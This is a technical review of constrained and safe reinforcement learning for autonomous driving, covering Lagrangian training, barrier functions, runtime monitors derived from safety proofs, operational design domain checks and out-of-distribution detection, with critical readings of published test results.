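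Baert and colleagues make the inferred constraints easier for an engineer to read and check. Their decision tree divides the feature space into boxes that contain the demonstrated behaviour, and the program turns the boxes into a logical formula. The safe region formed by these boxes is not always convex, although the paper argues that it is because each box is convex. In the paper's own navigation example, two boxes form an L. CoCoRL's proof, which relies on convexity, therefore does not carry over.

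They also found that constraints can transfer badly between tasks. A simulated robot learned either to reach a goal or to push a box to one, while avoiding hazards. On the pushing task, the robot's cost was 54.5 with constraints learned from the goal task, compared with 26.2 with constraints learned from pushing. Constraints learned from pushing were too strict for the goal task, where the robot's cost fell from 27.9 to 4.5 but its reward also fell, from 13.9 to 0.5.

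## How well do constrained policies drive in tests?

Constrained policies usually crash less in simulation than policies trained on reward alone. But in tests published in 2026, they still crashed often, and some kept their costs low partly by hardly moving.

### Crossing a junction without traffic lights

Li and colleagues compared several methods at a simulated junction in highway-env, training each three times. They counted a trip as a violation if it ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and as frozen if the car made too little progress and ran out of time. Their own method maximises a tail average and corrects the policy's actions with a control barrier function.

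| Method | Violations | Frozen trips | Successful trips | Average speed | Violations in denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint (soft actor-critic) | 21.1% | 3.5% | 75.4% | 8.5 m/s | 35.3% |
| Lagrangian, one multiplier | 12.4% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 m/s | 23.1% |
| Lagrangian, a multiplier for each state | 13.6% | 22.1% | 64.4% | 6.6 m/s | 22.3% |
| Tail average, no barrier function | 10.1% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 7.8 m/s | 15.5% |
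| Barrier function of fixed strictness | 4.6% | 86.2% | 9.2% | 3.8 m/s | 3.4% |
| Tail average and adaptive barrier function | 4.5% | 3.2% | 92.3% | 7.3 m/s | 7.9% |

The Lagrangian method cut violations by about two fifths but did not increase the number of successful trips, because trips in which the car froze increased by about as much as violations fell. Using a separate multiplier for each state should protect the car in every situation instead of only on average, but it did no better here.

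The benefit also shrank in heavier traffic. For the last column, Li and colleagues tested only left turns and raised the density from about 20 to 30 vehicles per kilometre, which was denser than the traffic used in training. The Lagrangian policy then committed more violations than the unconstrained policy had in normal traffic.

The barrier function of fixed strictness prevented most violations because it stopped the car from driving most of the time. Li and colleagues therefore vary its strictness. Five critic networks estimate the return of each action, and the software calculates uncertainty from how much the networks disagree and how widely the estimated returns vary. It relaxes the barrier condition when uncertainty is below the 95th percentile and tightens it above. The condition is therefore looser than the standard one for about 95 per cent of decisions, so the usual proof that the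 car stays in its safe set no longer applies. The 4.5 per cent violation rate is a measured result, equal to about one violation in 22 crossings.

### When a low cost means little driving

In common driving benchmarks, the cost stays at zero until the car hits something. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested whether a network that compares images with text could give a driving policy earlier warning of collisions. They started from PPO-Lagrangian, which combines the Lagrangian method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each policy update small. During training, the network CLIP compared images of the scene, which the policy never received, with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". A good score added to the reward, and a bad score went into the update of the multiplier.

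The main tests used MetaDrive, a simulator that builds road maps from blocks. The cost limit was an average of 25 per trip, and Tetteh and Fleming called a trip a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100. They ran 50 test trips with each trained policy.

| MetaDrive setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophes, with image scores | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
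| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 points |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 points |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 points |

The ordinary PPO-Lagrangian policies exceeded their own cost limit on the hard setting. Since 31.6 per cent of trips had a cost above 100 and costs cannot be negative, the average cost was above 31.6. The test scenarios came from the same pool as the training scenarios, so unfamiliar roads cannot explain this. One possible reason is that training measured the cost of randomly varied actions, while the tests removed the randomness.

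Adding the image scores reduced catastrophes by 12.2 percentage points on the hard setting but increased them by 18.7 points on the easy one, and Tetteh and Fleming have not identified why. The settings differ in map size as well as traffic density, so the results do not show that the method suits dense traffic. The size of the improvement is uncertain. When they repeated the training with the same configuration, the catastrophe rate changed by 11.5 points on the four hard-setting seeds common to both sets of runs, almost as much as the improvement.

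Some of the improvement may come from policies driving less. On the hard setting, 28.6 per cent of trips with image scores had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent of trips without them.

Tetteh and Fleming used a separate racing simulator to test whether CLIP's scores gave early warning of collisions. The scores should have risen in the 1 to 40 steps before contact, but every score was lower on average then than at other times. The multiplier could not have used a warning anyway, because the program averaged the scores over the trips in each batch of 20,000 steps, which removed their timing. The added term never exceeded 0.005, while the gap between cost and limit that it was meant to adjust had a typical size of 15.2.

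In the racing tests, cost was clearly a misleading measure of how well a policy drove. No policy completed any of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test runs. Across six methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance driven, so the methods with the lowest costs were mostly those that moved least. Distance did not fully explain cost, since four of the methods drove similar distances but their costs differed by a factor of 2.5.

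The choice of baseline could reverse the result. The version with image scores had catastrophes in 8.0 per cent of racing runs, compared with 2.5 per cent for a PPO-Lagrangian baseline with matching settings and 18.3 per cent for one with different settings.

### Traffic rules as costs

Rules about sequences of events, such as "stop at a red light until it turns green", need a memory variable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". A program turns each rule into an automaton, a state machine that tracks what has happened so far. During training, each violation the automaton detects adds to a total, which a Lagrangian method keeps near its limit. The policy also receives the automaton's state as an input, which supplies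 the memory.

Each method was trained with three random seeds in the CARLA simulator. The collision rate was 0.262 for ordinary PPO, 0.233 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.143 for the new method with a strict limit. But the rates varied by about 0.1 between seeds, so three runs are too few to establish which method is safest. Without the collision rule, the rate was 0.159, no worse than the 0.170 with the full set of rules and a looser limit. The paper also lists an average of 154.3 collisions for the strict version and 8.0 for ordinary PPO, which is hard to reconcile with the strict version's lower collision rate.

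None of these policies drove well. The strict version covered 7.7 per cent of its routes on average, the same as PPO-Lagrangian, and the looser version covered 23.6 per cent. The rules may help a policy that can already complete a route, but these tests do not show that.

### Why the multiplier swings

Part of the trouble with Lagrangian training comes from how the multiplier λ changes. If we ignore the floor at zero, its value after *t* updates is the starting value plus the sum of all past differences between the cost and the limit *d*:

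$$\lambda_t=\lambda_0+\alpha\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\bigl(J_C(\pi_\tau)-d\bigr)$$

Control engineers call this an integral controller, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. It reacts late in both directions. When the policy learns a rewarding but dangerous manoeuvre, the cost jumps, but λ needs many updates to catch up. Even as the policy becomes more careful, λ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. λ is then at its peak, which makes the policy too cautious. The cost drops below the limit, and λ slowly falls until the dangerous manoeuvre becomes attractive again.

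The multiplier also changes the size of each policy update. The update follows the gradient

$$\nabla J(\pi)-\lambda\,\nabla J_C(\pi),$$

so raising λ from 5 to 50 makes the cost part ten times as large. A step that was small enough at λ = 5 may now change the policy drastically. The critic networks learned their estimates from the old policy, so these estimates become unreliable just when the program needs them for the next update.

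This may also explain some of the frozen cars. A car that stays still in a safe place has almost no cost. If λ overshoots far enough, the penalty on even a small risk outweighs any reward gained by driving, and standing still becomes the best policy.

An established remedy is proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which adds one term that responds to how far the cost is above the limit now and another that responds to how fast it is rising. PID control reacts sooner but needs careful tuning for each task. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues add an observer, a calculation that estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or a shift in the policy. The controller then compensates for that change.

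They also tighten the limit gradually. If the cost starts at *x*₀ and is neither rising nor falling, the target at time *t* is

$$r(t)=d+(x_0-d)(1+ct)e^{-ct},$$

where *c* sets the speed. With a starting cost of 60, a limit of 25 and *c* = 0.1, the target is about 39 at *t* = 20 and 26 at *t* = 50. The multiplier therefore doesn't receive the full gap of 35 at the start. To control the size of the updates, they divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, a method they take from earlier work. At λ = 99, reward then has a weight of 0.01 and cost a weight of 0.99, so the weights always add up to one.

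In a simulated racing-car task with PPO, the standard Lagrangian method violated the limit during 81 per cent of training, PID control during 72 per cent and the new method during 47 per cent. In a task where a car pushes an object, the figures were 68, 62 and 42 per cent. With another common training algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), violations in the racing-car task fell only from 71 to 68 per cent.

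None of these tasks involves road traffic, and the figures describe training, not the finished policy. A crash in a simulator harms nobody, so when developers freeze a policy before release, steadier training matters mainly if it makes the final policy safer. Some evidence suggests that it does. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested finished PPO policies on a simulated swimming robot, violations were 14 per cent with their method and 28 per cent with PID control, at almost the same reward.

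### Training without a multiplier

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, remove the multiplier altogether. Their car has to follow a given path and speed as closely as possible without hitting anything. Let *V_l* be the total tracking error still to come and *V_h* the worst safety value during the rest of the drive, which is positive if the car will get too close to something. Training then solves

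$$\min_{\pi}\;\max\{\,V_h,\;V_l-z\,\},$$

where *z* is a budget for tracking error. The policy reduces whichever of the two terms is larger. For example, if *V_h* is 0.2, *V_l* is 5 and the budget is 6, the terms are 0.2 and −1, so the policy works on safety. If *V_h* is −0.3 and *V_l* is 7, the terms are −0.3 and 1, so it works on tracking. Nothing multiplies either term, so a long run of violations cannot inflate the gradient. And because *V_h* records the worst moment, safe driving at other times cannot offset a dangerous moment, as it can under a limit on average cost.

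While the car drives, the software searches for the budget at which a critic network predicts a safety value of −0.05. The search takes about 2.5 milliseconds. The margin below zero allows for errors in the critic's predictions, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can still make the car unsafe.

The tests covered six scenarios on a vehicle-in-the-loop platform, which connects a real electric car's hardware to simulated traffic. The scenarios involved lane changes, overtaking and junctions, with one stationary and one moving vehicle. The new method stayed safe in all six, DDPG-Lagrangian and a hand-designed controller in four each, and PPO-Lagrangian in two. In two of its failures, PPO-Lagrangian followed its path and did not avoid the stationary vehicle. Its tracking error in one of these was 0.93, compared with 4.86 for the new method, which had to leave the path to avoid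 a collision.

But safety did not always require such a large tracking error. In one of the overtaking scenarios, both methods were safe, with tracking errors of 1.92 for PPO-Lagrangian and 4.53 for the new method.

The evidence for steadier training is weak, because Yang and colleagues trained every method with a single random seed. Their plots show PPO-Lagrangian oscillating while the new method converges smoothly, but another seed might have given a different result. They also ran each method only once per scenario in the comparison. Even if the six scenarios were a random sample of traffic, six successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

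### Correcting a policy only where it fails

Retraining a policy to remove one kind of crash can introduce others. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* reports tests of a driving model that was unsafe, meaning that it collided or left the drivable area, in 244 of 1,708 scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving with a simulator. The researchers then fine-tuned the whole network by reinforcement learning on scenarios where it had driven unsafely. This fixed 111 of the 244 unsafe scenarios but made 593 previously safe ones unsafe, so the total rose to 726.

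Their alternative freezes the original policy network and adds a trainable branch that can adjust the planned trajectory. Two further networks determine when the branch acts. The first estimates whether the original policy would stay safe from the current state. The second estimates whether the car could still return to a state from which the original policy would stay safe. The branch intervenes when the first estimate falls below 0.3 and the second is at least 0.1, and it stops when the first estimate rises above 0.9.

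This repaired 117 of the 244 unsafe scenarios and made 13 of the 1,464 safe ones unsafe. The number of unsafe scenarios therefore fell by 43 per cent, from 244 to 140. In the scenarios that were already safe, the branch was active for only 1.2 per cent of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning, because both methods trained only on unsafe scenarios. Without ordinary driving in the training data, fine-tuning could make the network worse at it, whereas the frozen network's weights could not change.

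The paper proves that the edited policy keeps the car safe after any disturbance from which recovery is possible. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome and that the safe and recoverable states are known exactly. The implementation instead uses estimates from neural networks trained on simulated drives of limited length.

In one recorded scene, the car slows for a red light while another vehicle waits to pull out from the side. The original policy keeps slowing, the other vehicle pulls out, and they collide. The branch instead speeds the car up, and it passes first with 53 centimetres to spare. But the branch was trained to avoid collisions and stay on the drivable area, and that training gave it no incentive to stop for the light.

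Confidence-aware reinforcement learning, a method from 2023, has a similar structure. The learned policy drives only where it is estimated to perform better than a baseline policy, which drives the rest of the time. If the estimates are right, the car never does worse than it would with the baseline alone. This is useful for trying out reinforcement learning on a real car, but the guarantee is only relative to the baseline. Where the baseline follows other vehicles too closely, the combined system may do the same. Rare dangers also provide the least data for comparing the two policies, so a cautious version would leave most of them to the baseline.

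### From the simulator to the road

Most of these tests exclude perception errors. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) read the exact positions and speeds of other vehicles from CARLA, and their car's only sensor detects collisions. Yang and colleagues assume that nearby vehicles and roadside equipment transmit their data without delay or loss. On the road, a policy that learned to stay just within its cost limit could exceed it solely because the measured distances are wrong.

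The other road users in these tests are also easier to deal with than real ones, or at least more predictable. Li and colleagues' simulated drivers predict where they and others will be over the next two seconds and give way according to fixed priorities, so a policy can learn to rely on them giving way. In the recorded red-light scene, as in Wang and Althoff's motorway tests, the other vehicle replays its original path, so the test cannot show how a real driver would respond when the car suddenly speeds up.

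The MetaDrive tests could not show how the policies perform in unfamiliar conditions, because the simulator mapped every test scenario back into the training pool. Li and colleagues did test one such condition, denser traffic, and the Lagrangian policy's violations nearly doubled.

All these tests are too small to measure how often rare incidents occur. If a policy drove through all 1,708 nuPlan scenarios without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about one in 570, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming the scenarios were a random sample. Even the best methods here had incidents in 4.5 per cent of junction crossings and about 8 per cent of the nuPlan scenarios.

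## Which assumptions must be watched on the road, and how?

The proof behind a shield's 40.4-metre gap assumes that the car can brake at 4 m/s², but the shield checks only what the car does, not whether it can still brake that hard. Constrained policies also depend on simulator conditions that may not hold on the road.

A car therefore needs two kinds of run-time check. An action check compares the action the policy proposes with a fixed constraint, and an assumption check tests whether the assumptions behind the constraint's safety guarantee still hold. If the proposed action fails its check, the shield can substitute a safe one. This may not help when an assumption fails, because the shield would use the same false assumption to choose the substitute.

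*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies run-time monitoring to vision-based landing, likewise separates traditional safety monitoring from ODD monitoring. A car on an empty, snow-covered road may be outside its ODD but in no immediate danger, while a car well inside its ODD may be about to hit something.

### A signal for each assumption

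An ODD typically limits road type, traffic, weather, lighting, visibility and geography (*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A safety argument also relies on assumptions about the car itself and about other drivers. The table below gives an example of each kind of assumption, with a signal that a monitor could use.

| Kind of assumption | Example | Measurable signal | What the signal can miss |
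|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and road type | Divided road, no snow | Map position, thermometer, rain sensor, camera | Roadworks newer than the map |
| Sensor range | The sensors detect a stationary car at 60 m | Greatest distance at which they currently detect signs, markings or vehicles | Loss of range on an empty road, where there is little to detect |
| Tyre grip | The car can brake at 4 m/s² | Wheel slip for a given braking force | Ice further ahead |
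| Other road users | The car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at most | Its measured deceleration | What its driver will do next |
| Accuracy of perception | Distances are correct to within 1 m | Disagreement between camera and lidar | An error that both sensors share |

Some of these signals give much earlier warning than others. A thermometer can warn of possible ice before the car reaches it. Wheel slip reveals the available grip only when the car brakes, accelerates or corners hard, so at a steady cruising speed it gives little indication of how well the car could brake.

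A monitor can detect that the car ahead has exceeded its assumed braking limit only after it happens. In the standard example, with both cars at 20 m/s, if the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s², the gap of 40.4 metres is 2.8 metres too short, and the rear car has to brake at about 4.2 m/s² instead of 4 to avoid a collision. It can do this if the designers chose a cautious figure for its braking that left some reserve, which monitoring cannot replace.

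Researchers at the University of York divide run-time monitoring into three layers: physical, functional and self-awareness. In fog, a physical monitor would check how far the lidar can measure. A functional monitor would check whether the perception software still detects vehicles at the distance its contract specifies. The self-awareness layer covers the car's estimate of its own competence, such as how reliable its policy is in the current traffic. Separate layers are useful because one can fail while another appears to work. For example, the lidar may work perfectly while the software fails to recognise a person in a dark coat.

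### From contract to monitor

A contract already contains most of what a monitor needs. Suppose that a policy guarantees to stop for any stationary obstacle when driving at up to 20 m/s, provided that the sensors can detect the obstacle in time. Engineers can turn this into a monitor in four steps:

1. State the assumption so that it is either true or false at every moment. A car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s² travels 10 metres before braking and 50 metres while braking. The assumption is therefore that the car can see at least 60 metres ahead.
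2. Choose a signal, such as the greatest distance at which the sensors currently detect road markings.
3. Set a threshold for the signal, and a delay that determines how long it must stay below the threshold before the monitor reacts.
4. Name the response, such as slowing down until the car can again stop within the distance it can see.

Now suppose that fog cuts sight to 40 metres. The highest safe speed *v* is the one at which the car needs exactly that distance to stop:

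$$0.5\,v+\frac{v^{2}}{2\cdot 4}=40\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v=16\ \text{m/s}.$$

The car cannot reach this speed at once. If the monitor takes 1 second to react, the car covers 20 metres at its old speed. Slowing from 20 to 16 m/s at 2 m/s² takes another 2 seconds and 36 metres. The car therefore travels 56 metres before it is safe again, further than it can see. If a stationary vehicle emerged from the fog 40 metres ahead at the start of this period, and the car braked only at the assumed 4 m/s², the car would hit it at 12.6 m/s (about 46 km/h).

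Halving the monitor's reaction time would shorten the unsafe stretch by 10 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² would shorten it by 18 metres, but could surprise the driver behind. The monitor can remove the unsafe stretch only if it reacts before sight falls below 60 metres. If fog never reduces sight by more than 5 metres per second, a threshold of 65 metres is enough, because sight will still be at least 60 metres when the monitor reacts. From then on, the car's stopping distance shrinks faster than its sight.

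That threshold adds the assumption that visibility falls gradually, which a fog bank with a sharp edge would violate. If visibility drops instantly from 80 to 40 metres, no threshold on current visibility gives the car time to slow down. The car would need an outside warning, such as a forecast or a message from a vehicle ahead, or it would have to drive more slowly wherever fog banks are likely.

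Engineers also have to limit false alarms. If the car measures how far it can see ten times a second and one reading in a hundred is too short, a monitor that reacts to single readings will raise 360 false alarms an hour. Requiring five short readings in a row would almost eliminate them if the errors were independent, but it would delay a real alarm by 0.4 seconds, or 8 metres at 20 m/s. In practice the errors often come in runs, for example when an empty stretch of road has no markings to detect.

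### Can software check the whole ODD?

An ODD may contain hundreds of conditions, and a person who translates them into code by hand will make mistakes. *VeriODD* (2025), a tool by Rafie, Schindler and Rausch at Clausthal University of Technology, automates the translation. It reads an ODD in a structured text format that both engineers and managers can follow, and converts it into formulas for a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver can then check the ODD for contradictions, or check whether the current situation lies inside it.

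In one example, a parking assistant may operate in a curved space longer than 12 metres. Its operational design domain (ODD) excludes surfaces with puddles or snow if the car is also on the hard shoulder or partly in a traffic lane. The current space is curved, 13 metres long, covered in snow and on the hard shoulder, so the solver finds that the situation is outside the ODD.

Rafie and colleagues checked the translation with 145 unit tests. They also ran 10 to 5,000 situations against two ODDs, one with 6 variables and one with 1,000, and the total time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. This suggests that the method can handle large ODDs, although a car would also need a limit on how long each check takes.

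The rule excludes snow only on the shoulder and in the traffic lane, so a snow-covered space elsewhere is inside this ODD. If the engineers meant to exclude all snow, the solver could not detect the mistake, because the rule is consistent. The car's perception system also has to supply the entry "snow-covered", and it may misclassify snow as pale concrete.

Perception is also the difficulty in a current investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. The system includes software that is supposed to detect when poor visibility is degrading it and warn the driver. The American road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating this software in October 2024. The investigation now covers about 2.4 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes* reported in March 2026 that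 new data had raised concerns about the latest version as well.

In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information about a potential failure to alert the driver with enough time to respond (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The timing of the alert matters as much as detection. If a driver needs three seconds to take over, a car at 20 m/s travels 60 metres in that time, so even a prompt warning at the edge of the fog would come too late for an obstacle 40 metres away.

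### Two monitors from one proof

Engineers can also derive both kinds of check from a safety proof instead of choosing each signal and threshold separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) describes a method for this. Engineers first write a model with two parts, a list of the actions the car may take in each state and a set of differential equations that describe how the car then moves. They then use the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that any sequence of permitted actions is safe if the equations are accurate. Another tool, ModelPlex, turns the model into two formulas that the car can evaluate as it drives, and proves that they match the model.

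The *controller monitor* CM(*s*, *a*) is true if the model permits action *a* in state *s*, so it works as a shield. The *model monitor* MM(*s*′, *a*′, *s*) is true if, according to the model, action *a*′ in the previous state *s*′ could have led to the current state *s*.

Suppose a car at 20 m/s accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second. The model predicts a speed of 21 m/s and a distance of 10.25 metres. If the car measures a speed of 20.4 m/s, the model monitor returns false. The monitor does not identify the cause, which may be slipping wheels, a steeper road than assumed or a wrong measurement.

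No real car follows such equations exactly, so a model without tolerance would cause constant alarms. In a follow-up paper, *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer add a disturbance to the acceleration that can take any value within fixed bounds. With a bound of 0.5 m/s² in either direction, any speed from 20.75 to 21.25 m/s would fit the model in the example. But the proof must then allow for a disturbance that reduces braking. For a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises from 50 to 57 metres. Engineers who widen the bounds to avoid false alarms must therefore accept longer gaps.

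While the policy is learning, each cycle has four steps:

1. The model monitor checks whether the last movement fits the model.
2. If it does, the learner chooses among the actions that the controller monitor permits.
3. If it does not, the learner may choose any action at all.
4. The car carries out the action, and the learner updates its policy from the result.

An action *a* is therefore allowed at step *i* if

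$$CM(s_i,a)\;\lor\;\neg MM(s_{i-1},a_{i-1},s_i).$$

Fulton and Platzer remove all restrictions on the learner once the model has failed, because the proof can then no longer be used to tell safe actions from dangerous ones. On ice, for example, the model may still permit braking and forbid swerving when only swerving would avoid the collision. They call the method *justified speculative control* because the learner may try unproven actions only after such a failure.

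Their main theorem states that if the safety proof is valid and the environment follows the model, every state the car reaches is safe, including during training. The theorem holds for any learning algorithm, and it extends to the finished policy if engineers supply a fallback policy that they know to be safe.

The theorem does not cover the unrestricted actions in step 3. In the follow-up paper, Fulton and Platzer write that the guarantee is lost outside the model unless the deviations are bounded. The model monitor can confirm that the last half-second fitted the model, but it cannot detect that the car is about to drive from dry asphalt onto ice. The method also assumes that the car observes its complete state, which no car on a public road can do.

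### A cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that had to follow another in a straight line by braking, accelerating or holding its relative speed. They compared it with the same simple learning algorithm without monitors. After training, they started each policy from 12,848 combinations of distance and relative speed, leaving out those in which even full braking would end in a crash. In a second version, the simulator moved the cars 2 units closer together with a probability of 5 per cent, a disturbance the model did not allow for. The table gives the number of starting states that led to each result after 100,000 training steps.

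| Environment | Monitors | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Yes | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | No | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Random shifts in position | Yes | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Random shifts in position | No | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented every crash when the model was accurate and nearly every crash when it was slightly wrong. But the car with monitors followed the car ahead steadily from fewer than 4 per cent of its starting states. From the rest, it braked too often and lost the car ahead. It avoided crashes mostly by staying far behind, much as some constrained policies kept their costs low by hardly moving. The learner without monitors did even worse, so part of the problem was the learning algorithm, which Fulton and Platzer chose for its simplicity.

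They also tried rewarding the learner, after the model failed, for reducing the difference between the model's prediction and the measured result. This should lead the car back to conditions that the proof covers. When the probability of a shift was 50 per cent, the number of starting states that led to a crash fell from 41 to 34. At 5 per cent, it fell from 3 to 2. These differences are too small to establish much, and a shift of 2 units is mild compared with the failure a sheet of ice would cause.

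Step 3 does not suit a released car, because its policy is frozen and cannot learn from its mistakes on the ice. Step 3 would also be hard to defend in a safety case. A manufacturer would more plausibly keep the two monitors and have the car switch to a fallback when the model fails.

*Safe AI for CPS* offers another option, which is to give the car several verified models. After each movement, the program discards the models that do not fit and permits only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones. A car with models for dry, wet and icy roads would start with the long gaps needed on ice. A moderate braking test could then rule out the icy model and allow shorter gaps. Fulton and Platzer propose deliberately choosing actions that test the models in this way.

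This could help with the micro-ODDs of Koopman and colleagues, where the car has to determine which small region of its ODD it is in. But the guarantee requires at least one of the models to be accurate for the whole drive, and in its basic form the program never restores a discarded model. If it discarded its model of icy roads in the valley, the car would not have that model when it reached a frozen bridge. For use on real roads, engineers would have to make the program restore discarded models.

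### Choosing the response

When an assumption breaks, the car sometimes only has to slow down, as in the fog example, where it slows to 16 m/s. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) describes *conditional safety certificates*, which let engineers work out such graded responses before release. As with an ordinary certificate, experts or an independent body first check the safety argument manually. But a conditional certificate contains several variants, and each variant gives a guarantee only if other components meet certain demands and certain *run-time evidence* is true. Run-time evidence can be any check with a yes-or-no result, such as whether the temperature is above freezing.

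A certificate for the foggy road might permit 20 m/s with at least 60 metres of visibility, 16 m/s with at least 40 metres and 12 m/s with at least 24 metres. Below 24 metres, the car would have to leave the road at the next safe place. The car only has to find the best variant whose conditions hold, which is quick, and reviewers can read every possible outcome in advance.

Schneider and colleagues developed their example for farm machinery, where an implement such as a baler can take control of the tractor's speed and steering. Manufacturers cannot test every combination of tractor, implement and positioning system, so the machines must check on site whether their guarantees and demands match. A car maker that buys perception software from one supplier and a driving policy from another has a smaller version of this problem.

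The *dependability cage*, a design from Clausthal, combines monitors and responses in one structure around the driving system. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) describes its two original monitors. One checks whether the car behaves correctly, assuming the situation conforms to the specification. The other checks that assumption by determining whether training or testing covered the situation. The researchers have evaluated the first monitor on a prototype motorway pilot, with data from German roads.

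Later versions added a component that selects a driving mode. In *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (2023), a delivery vehicle can drive normally, drive in a degraded mode or enter a fail-safe mode. After it enters the fail-safe mode, only a remote operator can select the next mode. This prevents the vehicle from setting off again when a faulty signal briefly recovers, but the vehicle has to wait until an operator is free. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) also lets a person drive the vehicle remotely.

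*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) applies the design to perception and tests it in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. Its function monitor compares the objects detected by two neural networks, one using a camera and the other lidar. It considers only objects inside a *safe zone* around the car, which avoids alarms about distant objects that do not matter yet. The zone's size depends on the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions.

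In the test, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because the box was a real obstacle. However, with only two networks, the monitor cannot determine which is wrong, and it would have detected no disagreement if both had missed the box. The safe zone also depends on an assumed braking distance, so it would be too small on ice.

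In the full design, several networks would vote, and the car would switch to simpler lidar software that uses fixed rules instead of learning when a scene looked unfamiliar. Aslam and colleagues have not yet validated this switch, and their results are qualitative, without rates of missed or false alarms.

Stopping is also risky, because a car that stops in its lane in fog becomes a stationary obstacle for the driver behind, as in the earlier example. A fallback therefore needs its own contract, which should not rely on the assumption that has just failed. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that the timing and stopping strategy of fallback manoeuvres affect safety after a fault. It also describes monitors that detect when the car is approaching an ODD limit and restrict its behaviour before normal driving becomes unsafe.

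Mirzarazi's thesis *Enhancing Safety in Autonomous Driving through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts a safety layer around a learned policy. The layer blocks unsafe actions, adds redundant policies and includes a fail-safe strategy for ODD violations. Redundant policies trained in the same simulator may rely on the same failed assumption, so they may be an unreliable fallback when the car has left its ODD.

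Floods have caused Waymo's robotaxis two opposite problems. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled vehicles earlier in 2026 because they could drive through flooded roads. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Waymo then paused its service in the city. Avoiding deep water is the right decision for a single car, but a few stranded cars can block a street. No monitor inside a car can pause the service before the first car reaches the water, but an operator that watches the forecast could.

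### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

All these monitors check a list of conditions, and *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that no list can cover every driving situation. In June, InsideEVs reported a recall of robotaxis that could drive into closed construction lanes on motorways. A monitor that checked only weather, road type and sensor range would not have detected the closed lanes, although engineers can add a check for them once they know about the problem.

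*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that the limits of an ODD also may not match the limits of the training data. An ODD might permit both light rain and driving at dusk, while the training data contained hardly any rain at dusk. A car in those conditions would pass every ODD check, although its policy had almost no relevant training. Detecting this requires comparing current conditions with the training data instead of a written list.

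Engineers who derive monitors from a computer-checked proof will not overlook an assumption the proof depends on. But the proof covers only what is in the model. Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control model contains two cars on a straight line. If a pedestrian stepped into the gap between them, both cars would still be moving exactly as the equations predict, and the model monitor would keep returning true until the collision.

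## Can a monitor recognise a situation unlike those in training?

Researchers call a situation unlike the training data, such as the rain at dusk that passes every ODD check, *out-of-distribution* (OOD) or novel. Existing detectors recognise many such situations in simulation, but they are much worse at recognising the dangerous ones. They also raise so many false alarms that stopping the car at each one could do more harm than good.

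### Why novelty is harder to define for a policy

If a network classifies photographs only as cars or lorries, a photograph of a horse is out of distribution (OOD) because it belongs to neither category. A driving policy has no fixed list of categories that would define OOD situations in this way.

A situation can be new in several ways. The state itself may be new, such as a vehicle reversing along the hard shoulder. The state may be familiar but the dynamics new, as when the car brakes on ice and slows less than it did in training. Or each moment may look ordinary but the sequence may be new, as when the driver ahead brakes lightly every two seconds for a minute.

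As Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*, the policy's own actions also complicate the problem. Its small errors can carry the car into a novel situation even on an ordinary road, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photograph does not change which photograph it receives next.

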